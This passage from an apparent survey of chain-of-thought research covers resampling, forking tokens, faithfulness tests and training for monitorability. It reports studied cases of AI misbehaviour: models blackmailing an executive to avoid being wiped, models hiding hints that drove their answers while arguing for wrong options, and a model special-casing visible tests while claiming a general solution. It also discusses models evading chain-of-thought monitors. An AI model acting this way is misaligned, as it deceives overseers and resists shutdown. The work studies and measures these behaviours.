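The continuations are correct 95% of the time with the original step and 10% of the time with a different one. The total variation distance is 0.85 and the KL divergence is about 2.4. If the researcher had kept all 100 new versions, 78% would have been correct and the total variation distance would have been only 0.17, because the model usually writes the subtraction again. The 0.85 figure better measures the step's effect, but it is based on only 20 continuations.

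Resampling estimates the conditional probabilities in the product formula for a chain, $P(A\mid Q,S_1,\dots,S_k)$. It also isolates the effect of a step, because the text before the cut is identical in both conditions and only the text carries over from one token to the next. Any difference beyond sampling noise must therefore come from the step.

How often a sentence accompanies an answer does not show how much it influences that answer. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 decide whether to interview applicants for an IT job. Chains that contained "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a no 99% of the time, yet the sentence had almost no influence because earlier text had already determined the answer. A reminder that the question was only whether to interview the candidate raised the chance of a yes by up to 7.5 percentage points.

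### Single tokens that change the answer

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for "forking tokens", individual tokens with a large influence on the final answer. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 answer questions with greedy decoding. Then, at every position in each text, they took each next token with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from it. They weighted the results by the tokens' probabilities to get a distribution of final answers for each position.

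In one chain, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which is correct. At the 34th, greedy decoding picked "Mia", and after that nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born in 1967. The model's confidence in its final answer was about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last.

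Some forks were in less obvious places. In one GSM8K word problem, the likely answer depended on whether the next token was "by" or an opening bracket. A statistical test for sudden changes in the likely answer found at least one in 63% of chains on a task that involved joining last letters, 43% on MMLU and 27% on GSM8K, but none on a coin-flip task. Each figure comes from only 30 questions.

That test covers changes along the text the model wrote. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance of sampling a complete text without picking any alternative token that substantially shifts the distribution of answers. The chance averaged 18% on GSM8K and 13% on MMLU, because small risks at many tokens compound, as in LeCun's formula. For coin flips it was 20%, even though the greedy texts showed no sudden changes.

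With thirty continuations, the standard error is about 0.09 if an answer's true probability is 0.5, so a curve can jump even where the true probability hasn't changed. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) therefore took 200 continuations at each point for 100 multiple-choice questions, and 1,000 for two questions. They used two models with 8 billion parameters, one of them a reasoning model. With more samples, the curves became smooth except at a few forking points, where the distribution still changed abruptly. The remaining noise was inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, as expected for independent draws. Some of the irregularity in the GPT-3.5 curves was probably noise too. Most tokens seem to have very little influence on the answer.

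The method requires generating many tokens. The GPT-3.5 study used about a million per chain, and the 2026 study used 1.77 billion in all. Bigelow and colleagues reduced the number of continuations needed by locating the forks and then pooling the answer counts from neighbouring positions between them. With this smoothing, 30 continuations were about as informative as 100 without it. Smoothing gave no benefit at the largest forks, where accuracy matters most.

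### Training on the uncertain tokens

A cheaper way to look for forks is to measure how uncertain the model is about the next token. If the possible tokens have probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_V$, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_{j=1}^{V}p_j\ln p_j.$$

The entropy is zero when one token is certain. It is about 0.67 for a choice between two tokens with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and below 0.01 when a single token has a probability of 0.999.

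Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, calculated the entropy at more than a million positions in chains that the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote for AIME problems. Entropy was below 0.01 at just over half of the positions and above 0.672 at only a fifth. Among common tokens, those with the highest average entropy included "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which can start a new line of reasoning. Those with the lowest included word endings and fragments of code or formulas.

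They then trained Qwen3 base models with reinforcement learning, but let only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy affect the weights. These are average scores, in per cent, on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Base model | Trained on all tokens | Trained on the most uncertain 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 53.7 | 54.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 61.4 | 64.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 66.6 | 70.7 |

On the 2025 AIME, the largest model's score rose from 45.6% to 56.7%. Training on only the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results. This fits the earlier experiment in which replacing about 4% of a base model's tokens recovered most of the gain from reinforcement learning on AIME. Part of the reason may be that reinforcement learning shifts probability between alternatives, and there are almost no alternatives where one token already has a probability of 0.999.

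The models trained on uncertain tokens also wrote longer chains, which may account for some of their advantage. Uncertain tokens don't necessarily affect the answer. A model might be equally likely to write "so" or "thus" and reach the same answer either way, while a rare slip in a calculation could lead to a wrong answer even where entropy is low. Wang and colleagues did not resample answers at each token to measure its influence. But they found that lowering the temperature only at high-entropy positions reduced AIME scores much more than lowering it only at the other positions, which suggests that the model benefits from variety where entropy is high.

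### Plans, doubts and calculations

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled whole sentences in long chains. They used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's chains, and chose ten competition problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect chain. The chains averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, and they sampled 100 continuations at every sentence. If the continuations averaged half the length of the chain, this required about 30 million tokens per chain.

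Another language model labelled each sentence by its function. Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt, including those that returned to an earlier point, influenced the final answer more than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. A smaller Llama model showed the same pattern. Calculations were the most common type of sentence, about a third of the total, but once the reasoning has established what to calculate, the model usually writes much the same calculation each time.

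One problem asks how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The model first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20, which is wrong because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero does not count. Between sentences 6 and 12, the share of continuations that reached the correct answer fell steadily. In sentence 13, the model proposed converting the number to decimal, and the share rose sharply. In the rest of the chain, the model calculated that the number is 419,430, which lies between $2^{18}$ and $2^{19}$ and therefore needs 19 bits.

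An older way to measure influence is to interrupt the chain and force the model to answer at once. This method misses the importance of sentence 13, because the model has not yet done the conversion at that point. Unlike resampling, it ranks calculations as the most influential sentences overall. Forcing an answer shows when the text first contains the information the model needs, while resampling shows when the model becomes likely to produce that information. A long multiplication that the model always performs correctly therefore has no influence under resampling, although the model may be unable to answer without it.

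Bogdan and colleagues also examined the network's attention heads, the separate units in each layer that perform attention. Some heads concentrated on a few earlier sentences, and plans, doubts and checks received the most attention from them. Switching off the 512 most concentrated of the network's 1,920 heads reduced accuracy from 64% to 28%, while switching off 512 other heads from the same layers reduced it to 37%. But a sentence's share of this attention correlated only weakly (0.22) with its influence on later sentences, and checking sentences had little influence on the final answer when the researchers resampled them.

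### The chance of success along a chain

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, a study from Apple, track a single number. The potential of a partial chain is the probability that the model will reach the correct answer $y^*$ if it continues from there:

$$\mathrm{pot}(S_1,\dots,S_k)=P(A=y^*\mid Q,S_1,\dots,S_k).$$

They estimated the potential from 128 continuations at each point, mostly on AIME problems that the model solved only some of the time. If a model always succeeds, the potential is flat and can't be used to tell which steps affect the answer.

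The average potential across all the chains a model might write stays equal to the model's overall chance of success. Suppose this chance is 0.5, and the next step is equally likely to raise it to 0.8 or lower it to 0.2. The average is still 0.5. But 80% of the chains that succeed took the better step, so the average among successful chains is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Bachmann and colleagues proved that the average potential among successful chains never falls from one token to the next.

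Individual successful chains are much less regular. These are the percentages of correct chains on the 2024 AIME that showed each pattern:

| Model | Steady rise | Sharp fall | Sharp rise | Rise only at the very end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 36 | 18 | 36 | 0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 15 | 41 | 55 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17 | 40 | 37 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 | 33 | 46 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42 | 9.5 | 62 | 14 |
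| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45 | 5 | 40 | 20 |

Only the two Qwen3 models are reasoning models. Bachmann and colleagues conclude that reasoning models go on more unhelpful tangents, but their figures are mixed, since both Llama models had more sharp falls than the larger Qwen3 model. None of this contradicts the theorem, because it applies only to averages.

The steps that are hard for a model are not always the ones a person would find hard. In one chain, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 had to minimise a quantity that depended on the sides of a box. The potential dropped sharply when the model used a standard inequality that was too weak for the problem. The potential recovered when the model worked out that two sides must be equal, and rose again when it found the root of a cubic equation. The last large rise came from easy arithmetic that the model often got wrong. In another problem, a Qwen2.5 model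 set up two equations and solved for one unknown, which barely raised the potential. Substituting the result to find the other unknown raised it a great deal.

Where the potential stayed near zero until the end, the model had usually guessed. The smallest Qwen3 wrote a long chain that made no progress, then gave the correct answer, 80, and wrote that its reasoning did not support that answer. Such guesses inflate pass@k scores, which supports the objection to using those scores as evidence that reinforcement learning adds no new abilities.

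Bachmann and colleagues also gave weaker models the beginning of a stronger model's chain. On the 2025 AIME, the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters continued chains from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. As little as 20% of a chain significantly improved its accuracy and let it solve problems it had previously failed. Chains from its own family helped more, but those from gpt-oss-20b also helped. Older Qwen2.5 models improved similarly when given part of a clean solution that a much larger model had written after its reasoning.

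If the larger model's steps only gave it extra computation, they should not help a different model. But a weaker model may benefit just by copying the answer from the text. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) separates copying from use of the reasoning by giving the receiving model longer and longer openings of the chain. When the receiving model had to answer AIME problems immediately, the benefit came from extracting an answer already in the text. When it could continue reasoning, openings that did not yet contain the answer also helped. Gains from the first fifth of a chain are therefore better evidence of useful reasoning than gains from most of the chain.

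### Steps that come back

After a sentence is removed, a model may write the same idea a few lines later, which makes the sentence seem unimportant. Macar and colleagues address this by resampling repeatedly. If a similar sentence reappears, they cut the chain there and resample again. A sentence's resilience is the number of rounds it takes before the idea stops reappearing. They measure the sentence's influence using only continuations in which the idea never returns.

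They applied this to a fictional scenario in which a company is about to wipe an AI assistant whose inbox contains evidence that the executive in charge is having an affair. Four open reasoning models sometimes responded with blackmail. Their chains often included statements such as "My primary goal is survival", which had little influence even though they look like the motive. The models dropped these statements after one to four rounds, and removing them produced a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the threat had more influence. The simpler measure, which ignored reappearing ideas, had shown roughly equal influence for all types of sentence.

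Self-preservation may still have played a part, because the emails about the shutdown remained in the prompt and the model could react to them without stating a motive. Macar and colleagues describe the result as suggestive rather than definitive evidence.

They also tested whether the replacement text has to be something the model would plausibly write, by inserting sentences expressing doubt or ethical concern into the chains. Sentences written by hand, by other models, or by the same model in other contexts hardly changed the rate of blackmail. When the researchers instead sampled many next sentences from the model at that point and selected one with the desired meaning, the effects were much larger, and in some cases blackmail stopped entirely. The model often ignored text that did not fit. Experiments that insert handwritten mistakes to test whether a chain is faithful may therefore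 underestimate the chain's influence on the answer.

The difference was less clear in mathematics. Handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the next lines in 9% of cases, compared with 32% for the model's own sentences, but the model's own sentences had a slightly larger effect on average. This may be because a correction to a calculation can make sense whether or not the model wrote it.

### Steps that depend on distant steps

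Resampling gives the most direct evidence that steps behave as interacting random events, because it uses samples from the model to show how one step changes the probabilities of later ones. In one chain studied by Bogdan and colleagues, the model had to work out how many more 4s than 8s appear in the page numbers of a 488-page book. Writing that the difference was 187 − 98 = 89 raised the probability of each of six later doubts and checks by between 0.16 and 0.28. Writing the total number of 4s, in sentence 39, lowered the probability of a further check in sentence 83 by 0.22.

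The steps are unequal, since a few forks and plans account for much of the variation in the answers. It is harder to tell whether they are memoryless, because even in a Markov chain an early step can influence a distant one by changing the steps in between. Bogdan and colleagues' third method helps because it leaves the written text unchanged. They blocked all later attention to one sentence and measured how the model's predictions changed for each subsequent sentence. In the base-16 problem, blocking sentence 12, where the model decided to check its answer of 20 bits, had a marked effect on sentence 43, which gives the conflicting result of 19, and also affected sentence 66, which explains the difference. If each sentence depended only on the one before it, neither effect should have appeared.

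The size of these effects is uncertain because the network was not trained with attention blocked. They correlated with the resampling results at only 0.20 on average, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Still, links like these cannot be represented by a simple table of transitions, such as the one Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025) built from five types of step in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

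Influence can also build up over many steps, with no single step deciding the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 chains, each for a different question, in which the model followed the hint without mentioning it. They then added progressively longer openings of these chains to a prompt that contained the question but no hint, and sampled 100 continuations each time. The share that chose the hinted answer grew with the length of the opening, usually without a jump at any one sentence. Across all the chains they collected, the word "Wait" was 30% less common when the prompt included a hint. The hint had biased many small choices, including whether to reconsider, so a search for one decisive sentence would have missed most of its effect.

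## Behavioural tests of whether the written steps are faithful

In the experiment with the professor's hint, the chains never mentioned the hint, but it still influenced the answer through them. Researchers use "faithful" in three different senses, and whether these chains are faithful depends on which sense is meant.

Suppose the prompt for the apple problem includes a note that a professor thinks the answer is 49, and the model writes a chain that ends in 49. We can ask whether the answer depends on the chain, so that deleting or changing the working would change the 49. We can also ask whether the chain mentions what changed the answer, which here is the note, and whether it describes the procedure the network carried out internally. These questions can have different answers. For example, the model may need the line "23 + 20 = 43" to reach 49, even though the chain doesn't mention that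 the note made the plus sign more likely.

Behavioural tests use only a model's inputs and outputs.

| Test | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Plant a hint in the prompt | Whether the chain mentions something that changed the answer |
| Ask a question and its reverse separately | Whether the model justifies answers that contradict each other |
| Cut, alter or replace the chain | Whether the answer depends on the text of the chain |
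| Remove one step, or keep only one | Whether the answer depends on that step |
| Train on wrong steps | Whether the benefit of training on steps requires them to be correct |

These tests can show that the written steps are a wrong or incomplete description of the model's internal procedure, but they don't observe that procedure. Confirming that a description is right takes evidence from inside the network, using methods such as probes and circuit tracing.

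### Hints that the chain leaves out

Turpin and colleagues introduced the planted-hint test in 2023. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority. These features changed the models' answers, but the chains of thought gave other reasons.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They compared the models' answers to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. Some hints were fairly neutral, such as a Stanford professor's opinion or fake metadata that contained an answer. Others were more troubling, such as a message that the model had gained unauthorised access to the system, followed by the answer.

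When a hint had influenced the answer, it appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chain of thought 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. For the more troubling hints, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. The chains that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that included it, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

Anthropic's researchers noticed that the models seldom needed these chains to reach their answers. They therefore trained an earlier version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on hard mathematics and programming problems, where written reasoning is more useful, to see whether it would mention hints more often. The rate at first rose by 63% of its starting value on one test and 41% on the other, but levelled off at 28% on MMLU and 20% on GPQA despite much more training.

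They also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched a hint. The models learned to do so more than 99% of the time, but in most test settings their chains mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Often the chain contained arguments for the wrong option instead. The reward depended only on the answer, so the training did not encourage the models to write down the real reason.

Chua and Evans nevertheless found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) that reasoning models mention hints more often than other models do. Meek and colleagues saw a similar difference in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity*. With a professor's hint, the reasoning model QwQ 32B scored 81.7% on their measure, while Qwen 2.5 72B, which is larger but not a reasoning model, scored 43.9%. They also point out that most studies ignore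 the cases where a misleading hint leaves the answer unchanged, which make up 67 to 76% of the total. Many chains fail to mention the hint in those cases too, but this is a much smaller fault because the hint had no effect.

Young extended the test to 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model chose the hinted option with the hint and a different one without it. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the chain acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

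R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of cases, almost twice the rate that Anthropic reported. Young's hints were more explicit, the version of R1 may have changed, and the two studies judged the chains differently. The choice of judge can matter a great deal. Young also scored the chains with a method that first searched for telltale phrases, such as "professor said", and sent only the chains without any to a panel of three judge models. These are the percentages of chains that each method counted as acknowledging the hint:

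| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrases, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| The question's metadata gives this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Unauthorised access revealed this answer | 79.4 | 88.4 |

Claude judged whether the chain depended on the hint to reach its answer. A chain that mentions the professor but justifies the same option on other grounds could pass the phrase search and fail this test. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the phrase method, at 98.9%, and seventh by Claude's judgement, at 68.3%. When methods differ this much, a single percentage is hard to interpret unless the study explains what counted as a mention.

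The results also depend on which text the researcher reads, because reasoning models write a separate final answer after the chain. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched both texts for words related to the hint. Of the cases where a model followed a hint, 55.4% had such a word only in the chain, 0.5% had one only in the final answer, and 11.8% had one in neither. Someone who read only the answers would therefore have missed most of the mentions. However, some of the search words, such as "source" and "evaluation", are common enough to appear in a long chain by accident. Short answers also leave out most of the chain's content, so these omissions are not in themselves a sign of concealment.

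### What an omission means

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) argues against treating a chain as an explanation of how a model works. It estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers that used chains of thought treated them this way, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the case against chains relies too heavily on planted hints. They argue that any short account must leave things out because a network's computation is spread over many components, so a chain that omits a hint may be incomplete without being false.

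Zaman and Srivastava tested this with three small models from the Llama and Gemma families. By the usual test, at least 80% of the chains that followed a hint were unfaithful. They then gave these chains two other tests. Replacing the chain with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one model, so those answers depended on the chain.

In their other test, the researchers train the model to forget what a single step of the chain expresses, then ask the question again without a chain. If the answer changes, that knowledge probably helped support the original answer. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the testable chains contained a step that changed the answer when forgotten, whatever the task or hint. Gemma showed the reverse pattern, scoring high on the dots test and low on the forgetting test.

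Zaman and Srivastava also sampled up to 128 chains per question to see whether any would mention the hint. Their measure, faithful@k, is the chance that at least one of k chains mentions the hint, calculated like pass@k but only over chains that follow the hint. With the professor's hint, it reached almost 0.9 for Gemma at 16 chains but stayed below 0.5 for the Llama models. The models mostly failed to mention hints in metadata or visual markings, however many chains they wrote.

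They take the rise with the professor's hint as a sign of incompleteness. But faithful@k can be high even when mentions are rare. If each chain mentioned the hint with probability 0.13, the chance of at least one mention in 16 chains would be

$$1-(1-0.13)^{16}\approx0.89,$$

and someone who read a single chain would still learn nothing about the hint 87% of the time. The result shows that the model can write the missing reason, which is less than showing that the other chains are honest summaries.

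Their causal analysis supports the reply better. It separates the part of a hint's effect that passes through the chain from the part that reaches the answer directly from the prompt. Even chains that did not mention the hint carried some of its effect, which agrees with Macar and colleagues' finding that a hint can bias many small choices along a chain. The steps in such a chain help to produce the answer, rather than being added after it is settled. But the chain is still misleading about why the model chose that answer, because it does not mention the professor.

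Anthropic's researchers also acknowledge that the multiple-choice questions in these tests were not hard enough to require a chain. They suggest that on harder tasks a model might be unable to avoid writing down its real reasoning. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind later tested this idea in *Claude, GPT, and Gemini All Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) and found that chains are more faithful when the model needs them to complete the task. A planted hint makes the chain almost unnecessary, because it gives the model the answer.

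### Contradictory answers without hints

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful chains in ordinary prompts, which contain no planted answers. They asked models pairs of questions with opposite answers, such as whether river A is longer than river B and, in a separate session, whether B is longer than A. Models answered yes to both or no to both at low rates, and wrote a plausible argument each time.

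One contradictory pair could result from ignorance, since a model that guessed at random would contradict itself on half of all pairs. A consistent lean towards "yes" or "no" on many similar pairs is better evidence of unfaithfulness, because it suggests that something other than the stated facts affects the answer. The chains justify each answer with facts about the subject and do not mention the lean.

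This test doesn't rely on an artificial hint, but it applies only to questions that researchers can reverse. It also can't show which chain in a pair is unfaithful. The chain with the right answer might report the facts that determined that answer, and the lean might have affected only the other chain.

### Cutting, spoiling and replacing the chain

Researchers can test whether an answer depends on its chain by altering the chain and checking whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023. They tried cutting the chain short and asking for an answer, inserting mistakes, rewording the text without changing its meaning, and replacing it with filler. They found that how much the chain influenced the answer varied greatly between tasks.

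In the apple problem, a researcher might change "23 − 20 = 3" to "23 − 20 = 5" and let the model continue. An answer of 11 would show that the model used the altered line. An answer of 9 is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the chain or may have noticed the error and corrected it. If rewording the steps without changing their meaning changes the answer, the model may have relied on features of the text that a reader would not notice. The filler test relies on meaningless tokens contributing nothing, but some models can use them for extra computation.

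The simplest test removes the whole chain. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) asked four models for direct answers to 100 GSM8K problems, compared these with answers that followed a chain, and counted a chain as faithful if the two answers differed. They differed for 54% of GPT-5.2's chains, 44% of DeepSeek-V3.2's, 27% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 26% of Gemini 3 Flash's. By this definition, a model that learns to solve a problem without a chain counts as less faithful, even if its chains stay the same.

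The score can also be unstable. When Mehta sampled five chains per problem instead of one, Claude's score rose from 27% to 89%. Sampling more chains should not change the average share of chains whose answers differ from the direct answer, so the jump probably comes from how the study collected or compared the answers.

### Necessary and sufficient steps

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested single steps in 16 models. A step is necessary if removing it changes the answer, and sufficient if the model gives the same answer when it receives that step alone. With $N$ for the share of necessary steps and $S$ for the share of sufficient ones, their score is

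$$N\times(1-S).$$

It is close to 1 when every step is necessary and none is sufficient. These are some of their percentages for judging whether film reviews are positive or negative and for GSM8K:

| Model | Reviews: necessary | Reviews: sufficient | GSM8K: necessary | GSM8K: sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 8.8 | 80.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8 | 91.4 | 4.8 | 88.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8 | 96.7 | 3.6 | 93.4 |
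| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1 | 60.7 | 28.4 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | 35.6 | 40.0 | 92.5 | 6.7 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 87.5 | 1.7 |

Basu and Chakraborty describe three kinds of chain. In "genuine reasoning", the chain improves accuracy and single steps matter. In "scaffolding", the chain improves accuracy, but the model can do without any particular step. In "decoration", the chain doesn't improve accuracy and single steps don't matter. DeepSeek-V3.2 is an example of scaffolding. Asking for steps raised its GSM8K accuracy by 55 percentage points, but fewer than 4% of the steps were necessary.

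A low score is unsurprising on easy tasks, because a capable model can do them without a chain of thought. One review in the study reads, in full, "very, very slow", and GPT-5.4 wrote five steps about it, each of which was enough to identify the review as negative. To test whether the task mattered, Basu and Chakraborty wrote artificial reviews that combined praise with criticism, such as terrible acting with a beautiful story. On these reviews, the share of necessary steps rose from 3% to 35% for Claude, from 8% to 28% for DeepSeek and from 18% to 30% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B.

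Even in arithmetic, removing steps from a finished chain can understate their importance. If "23 − 20 = 3" is deleted from the apple solution, the next line is still "3 + 6 = 9", and the model can copy the 9. The subtraction then looks unnecessary and the addition sufficient, though the model may have needed the subtraction to write the addition. Resampling the rest of the chain after the deletion would test whether it did.

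The highest scores are also doubtful. A review has only two possible labels, so a model that saw a single step and guessed at random would recover its original answer about half the time. o4-mini did so only 1.6% of the time, probably because many of its responses to altered chains contained no usable answer and were counted as changes. The claim that Kimi K2.5 cannot function without a chain has a similar problem. When told to answer directly, the model scored 0% on a two-way question, while guessing would give 50%.

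This weakens Basu and Chakraborty's conclusion that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks produces genuine reasoning, although R1's results on GSM8K still support it. They also cite Han and colleagues, who found that training that rewarded only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy stayed about the same. The effect of such training probably varies with the task and the measure.

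### Training on steps from another problem

If training on written steps helps because the model learns the procedure in them, wrong steps should help much less. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this on mazes, where a program can check every step. They trained small transformers from scratch to find a path through a 30-by-30 grid. In each training example, the path came after a trace of A\*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the square with the lowest estimated total distance from start to goal.

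They then made a second training set by swapping the traces between mazes. Each example still had the right path, but its trace described a search through a different maze. The table gives the percentage of test mazes each model solved. One pair of test sets used the same kind of maze as in training, and the other used open, cave-like mazes that neither model had trained on.

| Training mazes | Traces | Same kind of maze | Cave-like maze |
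|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0 | 0.1 |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3 | 11.7 |
| Randomly placed walls | Correct | 56.2 | 62.1 |
| Randomly placed walls | Swapped | 89.1 | 95.4 |

The models trained on swapped traces did as well as or better than those trained on correct ones, although none of the traces they wrote was valid for the maze they were solving. Even the models trained on correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace before a correct path. This happened in about 2% of correct solutions on loop-free mazes of the usual difficulty, and in almost half on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training.

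As the share of swapped traces in a smaller training set grew, accuracy first fell and then recovered, so mixing the two kinds of trace was worse than using either alone. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the traces need to be consistent but not correct. When every trace is irrelevant, the model can learn to ignore the trace's content and rely on the maze. In a mixed set, some traces are useful and others are misleading, and the model may have no easy way to distinguish them.

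Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct paths did not reliably make the traces valid either. For the model trained on correct traces from mazes with randomly placed walls, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct solutions with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. In the loop-free mazes, both rose.

These experiments show that steps do not always have to be correct for a model to benefit from training on them. They do not show that a model trained on correct traces ignores them. Testing that would require altering the model's traces during a test. The result also depends on the task. In He and colleagues' permutation task, filler could not replace the running results, because the model needed each one to work out the next. A maze model writes its answer, the path, one move at a time, so it may have less need for a trace to hold intermediate results. Pretrained models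 might also behave differently from these small transformers, though Valmeekam and colleagues report broadly similar results after fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on the mazes.

### The case against reading traces as thoughts

Several of the same researchers draw a wider conclusion in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025). They accept that intermediate tokens improve accuracy, but object to the assumption that these tokens have a meaning that users can rely on to understand or trust the answer. For instance, DeepSeek's report on R1 highlighted an "aha moment" in which the model appeared to have a sudden insight. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that "aha" is only another token in the context of the next forward pass, and that a model trained on human writing will imitate the phrases people use when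 they solve problems.

They make the same argument about length. A transformer trained on complicated mazes often wrote extremely long traces when there were no walls between the start and goal, even though such problems require almost no search. A long chain is therefore not a reliable sign that a problem is hard or that the model has done useful computation.

When researchers fine-tuned models on different kinds of reasoning trace, R1's long, wandering traces gave the best accuracy, but users rated them the least interpretable. In another experiment, users who could not check answers themselves trusted an answer more when it came with a trace or a summary of one than when it came alone, whether or not it was right. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore recommend checking solutions directly. They suggest treating a chain as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely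 and that people need not be able to understand.

The evidence on trust is a good reason not to accept an answer just because its chain sounds convincing. The broader claim is harder to reconcile with the resampling experiments on larger models. "Aha" may not correspond to an inner event, but a sentence that proposes converting a number to decimal can still lead to the conversion. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that some passages may be interpretable but object to relying on this. A forum post, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, argues, by contrast, that people stretch the true claim that chains are not always trustworthy into a general dismissal of them.

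### Training chains to be more informative

Developers can also try to make chains more useful to readers, partly to help with oversight. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that reading chains can reveal misbehaviour far more effectively than checking actions and outputs alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes makes chains more informative as a side effect, but *Monitorability as a Free Gift* found that this depends strongly on the training data.

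In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) train models directly for monitorability. They aim to increase the mutual information between chain and output, which measures how much the chain reduces uncertainty about the output for someone who already has the prompt. An earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, proved that a chain must share some information with the output to be useful to an overseer. This is not sufficient, because the overseer must also be able to extract that information.

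For each question $Q$, the model writes $n$ chains $T_1,\dots,T_n$, each followed by an output. If output $O_i$ has $|O_i|$ tokens, chain $T_i$ receives the reward

$$r_i=\frac{1}{|O_i|}\left[\ln P(O_i\mid Q,T_i)-\ln\left(\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}P(O_i\mid Q,T_k)\right)\right].$$

Suppose there are four chains and the output is a single token. If the output has probability 0.9 after its own chain and 0.1 after each of the others, the average is 0.3 and the reward is $\ln 3\approx1.10$. If it has probability 0.9 after all four, the average is also 0.9 and the reward is zero. A question that gets the same answer after every chain therefore gives the model nothing to learn from.

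Anwar and colleagues cap the reward for the most informative chains in each group, so that training concentrates on the less informative ones. They also penalise the model for changing the output it produces from a given chain. Without that penalty, the model could raise its reward by giving its text new meanings, which would not help anyone else reading it.

In one test, the researchers first trained OpenAI's open 120-billion-parameter model to write shorter chains. On GPQA, this lowered a judge model's rating of the chains' completeness and readability from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss and kept 80% of the reduction in tokens.

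Another test used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that often cheated on programming tasks. It wrote code that handled only the visible test cases, while its chain described a general solution. A separate model read the chains and tried to identify the cheating.

| | Before | After | Reward for length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs that really solved the task | 11.2% | 48.6% | 26.5% |
| Cheating programs identified | 1.4% | 37.4% | 3.9% |
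| Other programs wrongly flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% | 3.0% |

The last column shows that longer chains account for little of the improvement in detection. Much of the change was in the model's behaviour, since it wrote more chains that led to honest solutions. The researchers also checked whether the chains had become informative only because they included the final answer. Removing the copied answers made almost no difference.

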